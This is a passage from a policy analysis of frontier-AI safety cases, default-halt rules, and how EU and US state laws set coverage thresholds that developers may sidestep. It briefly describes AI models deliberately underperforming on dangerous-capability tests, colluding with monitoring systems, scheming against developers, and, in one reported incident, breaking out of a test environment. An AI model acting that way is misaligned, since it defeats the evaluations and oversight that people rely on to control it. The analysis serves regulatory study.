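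These figures are too coarse to show whether total safety investment rose when a duty took effect. Cheng points out that the roadmap in Anthropic's new public commitments had no goal for alignment, although it is meant to set out some of the company's highest-priority safety goals. Anthropic does a lot of alignment research anyway, but it has not given outsiders a target to judge that work against.

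### When a full safety case might be possible

Experts disagree about how soon anyone could write a convincing safety case for a highly capable model, partly because they have different risks and levels of confidence in mind. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote *Affirmative safety*, thinks developers can already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse. He cites Anthropic's safeguards, which withstood thousands of hours of attempts by fairly skilled contractors to bypass them. But for AI far more capable than people, he does not expect high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least five years. Researchers have little agreement on how to justify the safety of such systems, and they can't learn how by trial and error.

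Clymer nevertheless thinks that developers could become more than 90 or even 95 per cent confident, given a couple of years of careful research. They would start with an AI system they had good reason to trust on certain tasks and have it help build and check a slightly more capable one, then repeat the process until they reached a very advanced system. But doubts accumulate with each step. If developers are 99 per cent confident in each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, their overall confidence is about 90 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would require about 99.5 per cent confidence in each step.

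Even 95 per cent confidence leaves a risk of up to 1 in 20, which is 5,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 in the paper Clymer co-wrote. A regulator that applied that limit would refuse the case. Whether it should refuse depends partly on what would happen otherwise, since other developers might build the same system with less care.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have described several technical obstacles to showing that a model is safe. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would undermine an argument that it is too weak to cause harm. If a second AI system monitors the first, the two might collude. A model might also misbehave only in situations that the developer never tested. The researchers thought interpretability research needed much more progress before it could support arguments based on a model's internal workings.

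Greenblatt was more pessimistic. In January 2025 he wrote that if very powerful AI arrived within about four years, companies would probably not be able to make high-assurance safety cases in time. To make them, companies would have to protect their models from the most capable state hackers and deal with models that might be scheming against them, and he doubted that they would manage either. He also thought companies were unlikely to slow down voluntarily if they couldn't make such cases. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which is consistent with that prediction.

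These forecasts are in calendar years, but METR's findings suggest that capabilities at Anthropic have recently been advancing about twice as fast as before. At that pace, five years would bring about ten years of progress at the old rate. AI might also speed up safety research, but it helps most with well-specified tasks, and researchers still have to work out what evidence would show that a model is honest.

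Greenblatt also worries that people are designing tests that would go into a safety case if the results were good, but would not change anyone's plans if they were bad. Under today's voluntary promises, a developer can release a model after a bad result. A default-halt rule would take away that choice, but it would also make a bad result much more expensive, so the developer would have more reason to avoid running a test it might fail.

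## How AI developers respond to the limits of coverage and to borders

A default-halt rule stops only the models that the law covers, so a developer that expects its safety case to fail can try to build, describe or locate its model so that it falls outside the law. Existing laws with coverage thresholds in the European Union and several American states show where the gaps would be. These laws impose much lighter duties than a halt, so companies have had less reason to exploit the gaps than they would under burden reversal.

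### How the laws decide what they cover

The main test for coverage in both the EU and California is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the AI Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that most of the law's duties apply only if the developer also meets a revenue test.

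| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company revenue | No minimum | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates, for most duties |
| Later versions | The same model, if the original developer makes them | The developer sets its own test for a "substantial" modification |
| Internal use | Counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU | Large developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments |

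New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same limits on coverage as California. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that New York covers only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, but DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended law without that cost threshold.

Specialists disagree about how many models these laws cover. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model reaches 10^26 operations, but the Carnegie Endowment reports that outside analysts think a few do. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Brookings is probably wrong, but outsiders have to estimate compute because developers rarely publish it.

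### Smaller models with similar abilities

For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A developer can reduce this figure through distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds. The developer then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a trillion of them written by the large model. Training the small model takes 3 × 10^24 operations, and generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts both of these but not the compute used to train the large model, so the total is 5 × 10^24,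 half the European threshold. If the developer made the generated text public, it could also leave out the compute used to generate it. The small model would usually be weaker than the large one, but it might be much more capable than its official compute suggests.

The Commission's draft guidelines were stricter and would have counted the larger model, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which recommends counting it.

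A developer can also let its model use more compute for each answer, and this compute doesn't count towards either threshold. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering uses roughly 100 times as much compute per answer as one that writes 1,000, and can solve harder problems.

Training methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, about 27 months after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, developers could match its performance with 10^25. The newer model would be just as dangerous but fall well below California's compute threshold.

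The EU partly guards against this because its compute threshold is only a presumption. A model that matches the capabilities of the most advanced ones legally counts as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is too weak to pose such risks, but it has the burden of proving this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards to escape classification. In California, the compute threshold is part of the legal definition, so the law doesn't cover a model below it, however capable the model is.

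### Large laboratories with little revenue

Revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build, because investors may pay for training long before customers do. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year while planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. If a company with no sales trained a model above California's compute threshold, it would have to report serious incidents but would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

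California legislators widened this gap to win over opponents of the bill. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would count a developer as "large" if it had earned more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a heavily funded company with modest sales, but one with no sales would escape the duties for large developers.

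### Updates, previews and internal models

Under EU rules, a model remains the same model through everything its original developer does to it after the main training run starts, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training into several updates. But under a default-halt rule with the same definition, acceptance of an early version might also cover a much more capable later version, unless the law required a new safety case after major changes.

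Other companies that modify a model have more leeway, because they normally become responsible for the result only if they use more than a third as much compute as the original developer did. If the original model took 9 × 10^25 operations, another company could normally add almost 3 × 10^25 without becoming responsible. That is nearly three times the amount at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk. But the one-third figure is only an indicator, and the Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

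Labeling a model "preview" or "experimental" should not matter much in the EU, where supplying a model free of charge can still count as placing it on the market. In California, a developer must issue a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, but giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deploying it. A company could therefore describe a very large preview as an evaluation, though a court might disagree that evaluation was its main purpose.

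California doesn't require developers to publish a report on a model they never release. Large developers must still cover internal use in their safety plans and send the state summaries of any assessment of its risks, normally every three months. It is harder to tell whether European law covers a model that only helps researchers build the next one, because such a model is arguably essential to a later product but no customer ever uses it. The gap matters because models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

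### Disputes over classification

Google defended its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by telling journalists that the March 2025 release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. Critics thought a model the public could already use needed a report. The label gave Google a few more weeks. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Neither company was breaking a law, because SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026.

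The first dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against deception and sabotage that its own safety framework required at that risk level. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so leaving out those safeguards would have been illegal.

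OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had not found this ability in the model. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure the ability and was relying on substitute measures. Under burden reversal, that uncertainty would have counted against release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

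In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the Midas Project's account of several other cases. On 12 February 2026 Google released a version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that the company had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had run on the new model from the start.

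The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro exaggerates the change, because Deep Think spends longer on each answer. The previous version of Deep Think is a fairer baseline, and Google had reported a score of 45.1 per cent for it. Performance still nearly doubled from that baseline, which seems material regardless of the underlying model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week after publishing this rule in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. It kept the model on sale, and later released another, Grok 4.1 Thinking, that scored 49 per cent. On a test with 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so a score of 49 would be weak evidence that the model met the limit.

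The Midas Project made most of these accusations itself, so its account is not neutral. But no independent body could rule on any of the cases before release. The companies classified their own models, and in each case they chose the classification that let them release without further delay.

Anthropic avoided such disputes by publishing a separate framework to comply with SB 53 just before the law took effect, leaving its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. When a law enforces whatever a company promises, the company has a reason to promise less. A regulator that set minimum contents for a safety case would remove much of this incentive.

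### Avoidance or ordinary progress

Developers have commercial reasons to do many of the things that would take them outside these laws. Distillation makes models cheaper to run, and it became popular years before anyone wrote a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, had 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips, which is enough to explain why it used so little compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, mainly because OpenAI had found it could gain more from additional training after the main run.

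Researchers do not seem to have published a statistical study of whether models cluster just below a compute threshold, as French firms appeared to cluster at 49 employees. They would have little data, since Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above the European line by June 2025. If researchers expected three models just below a threshold, chance alone would produce six or more about 8 per cent of the time, so they would need to find at least seven to reject chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Errors in the compute estimates would also spread a real cluster over a wider range. The Commission lets developers report figures accurate to within 30 per cent, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 operations could really have taken 1.04 × 10^25.

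The classification disputes are better evidence of avoidance than the trend in compute, because the companies were interpreting rules rather than choosing a technology. But the disputes don't show what a company would have done without the rule. OpenAI, for example, might have released GPT-5.3-Codex with the same safeguards anyway.

### Threats to leave

A company can move its headquarters, training, testing or release, and each move has a different legal effect. Moving headquarters does little to avoid the American state laws, which, according to Crowell & Moring, apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. The EU's rules likewise apply to developers anywhere in the world that place a model on the European market.

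Companies have nevertheless warned that strict laws would drive the industry away. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that engineers and entrepreneurs could leave California because of SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, so it is unknown whether companies would have left.

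OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The company stayed in California, and in August 2026 it asked the state to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation, along with stronger security requirements. SB 53 is mild, so OpenAI's response to it is weak evidence of how companies would react to a halt. But the company's change of position suggests that regulators should treat an early warning of this kind as a negotiating position.

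OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and in July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports, but this didn't exempt it from the Act.

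Companies can press for lighter rules, which is cheaper than leaving a jurisdiction. In August 2025 Meta set up a fund to support California candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on schedule in August 2026.

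### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have delayed or withheld products in Europe much more often than they have left. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months late. OpenAI's video generator Sora took less than three months. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from developers based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them.

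Most of these decisions had little to do with rules on catastrophic risk. Google and Meta were dealing with data protection law, and Apple blamed a competition law. The delays show that companies can release a product in one market before another when regulation makes this worthwhile, but not that the products were safer when they reached Europe or that the AI Act caused the delays.

Withholding a model from the EU is also legally complicated. If a developer supplies the model to a company elsewhere that builds it into a product for Europeans, the Commission normally holds the developer responsible. The developer can avoid this by clearly forbidding the model's use in the EU. A company that ignores the ban then becomes responsible, even though it may know little about how the model works.

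### Where training and testing happen

New data centres have mostly gone where developers could get electricity and build quickly. OpenAI and its partners chose Abilene, Texas, for the first site of their Stargate project, and xAI converted a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, to start training within months. New York's legislature had already passed an AI safety bill when Anthropic announced data centres in Texas and New York in November 2025, so the bill apparently did not deter Anthropic from building there.

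These choices are a poor test of how developers respond to safety law, because under current rules developers gain nothing by moving their computers if they still sell the model in the same places. New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops a model in the state, but the statement mainly identifies the company and its owners. A default-halt rule that applied before training would give developers a reason to train elsewhere. A developer could train in a country without the rule, use the model there for research, and ask for acceptance only when it wanted to sell the model at home.

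Voluntary testing is the easiest activity for a developer to move or stop. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic might have had good reasons, but the institute had no power to require access. A country could therefore lose the ability to test a model even if no company leaves.

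### Whether large markets export their rules

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules everywhere because Europe is too large a market to abandon and making separate products costs too much. The effect depends on whether a company can cheaply operate differently in different markets.

How far a European rule affects AI elsewhere depends on the safeguard. If a developer has to test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Europe, the results are just as useful in America, and training a second model solely to avoid the test would be wasteful. But a developer can switch a filter on or off according to where the user is. European law is therefore more likely to influence safety research and training worldwide than to restrict how people outside Europe use the finished model. A halt could also remain local, as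 the staggered product launches suggest.

Opponents of strict national rules fear the reverse, that a country which slows its own developers will lose the lead to less careful ones abroad. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first company to build a very powerful system gains a decisive advantage. A careful domestic company has an 80 per cent chance of being first, and a careless foreign rival has the other 20 per cent. The careful company has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first, and the rival has a 10 per cent chance if it is. The overall risk is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent. A default-halt rule then halves the careful company's risk to 1 per cent but delays it so much that its chance of being first falls to 50 per cent, which raises the overall risk to 5.5 per cent. If its chance of being first had stayed at 80 per cent, the overall risk would have fallen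 to 2.8 per cent. With these numbers, the rule reduces the overall risk only if that chance stays above about 71 per cent.

The conclusion depends on the numbers, and it assumes that being first matters so much and that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. A foreign company that learns from the leader's published research, or distils the leader's models, will slow down too if the leader does. An American rule would slow many of the competing developers at once, while a British one would have little effect on who wins.

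Competition can also make a careful company less careful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended dropping the company's promise to pause by saying that it couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A national rule would at least remove this pressure between domestic rivals. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the industry must slow down and asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Without an exemption, developers that agreed to delay their products might be sued for restricting competition. However, an agreement between American companies would not bind foreign ones, so the international objection would remain.

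A strict rule could also give established developers an advantage over domestic rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the duties OpenAI requested in 2026 could act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had argued a year earlier that young companies often could not absorb such costs. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway.

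### Closing the gaps

Lawmakers could make coverage depend on what a model can do. The EU's power to designate models partly allows this, but the Commission has been slow to develop it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold and gave less priority to the Commission's criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to.

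A capability test also gives developers a reason to find their models incapable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The pressure would probably be greater under a default-halt rule, so someone other than the developer would need to run the test. A rule that applied before training could not use a capability test, because the model would not exist yet, but it could use a compute threshold, because developers plan their compute in advance.

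Duties on internal use would cover models that a company never sells. OpenAI's proposal to California would do so through monitoring, though the company warned that its own stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, lists a stricter possible rule that would require approval even for internal deployment. The think tank IFP would instead set thresholds for automated AI research. A company that exceeded one would have an incentive to move resources from the risky work into making AI more widely useful or making the research safer. These thresholds would cover the internal research models that a release rule misses, but regulators would need a reliable way to measure how much of the research was automated.

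The law New York signed in December 2025 also covered models made by distilling a larger frontier model, according to Jones Walker. The definition as amended in March 2026 no longer includes them, according to DWT. SB 1047 had a comparable clause for fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. It would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California Assembly analysis.

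Counting the large model's training would bring the small model in the earlier example to about 1.25 × 10^26 operations, above both thresholds. But it would also cover every tiny model distilled for use on a phone. A version of New York's bill dealt with this by covering distilled models only if they cost more than $5 million in compute. A broader clause could disregard any arrangement made mainly to escape the law, as some tax rules do. The regulator would then have to prove why a developer chose a smaller model, which is hard when the smaller model also saves money.

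Thresholds need to move both up and down as methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, even if small models became dangerous. It would handle modified models better, because officials would set the criteria for when one needs a new risk assessment. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether outsiders can verify which models those definitions cover.

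A market-access condition would make relocation less attractive, but it would not apply to a model that a company trained and used entirely abroad. Only an international agreement could cover that case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that such an agreement might ideally require international approval of a safety case. But the paper considers the science of AI safety too undeveloped for this and analyses limits on training compute instead. An agreement built on those limits would not cover distilled models or extra computing when a model is used unless countries negotiated separate rules for them.
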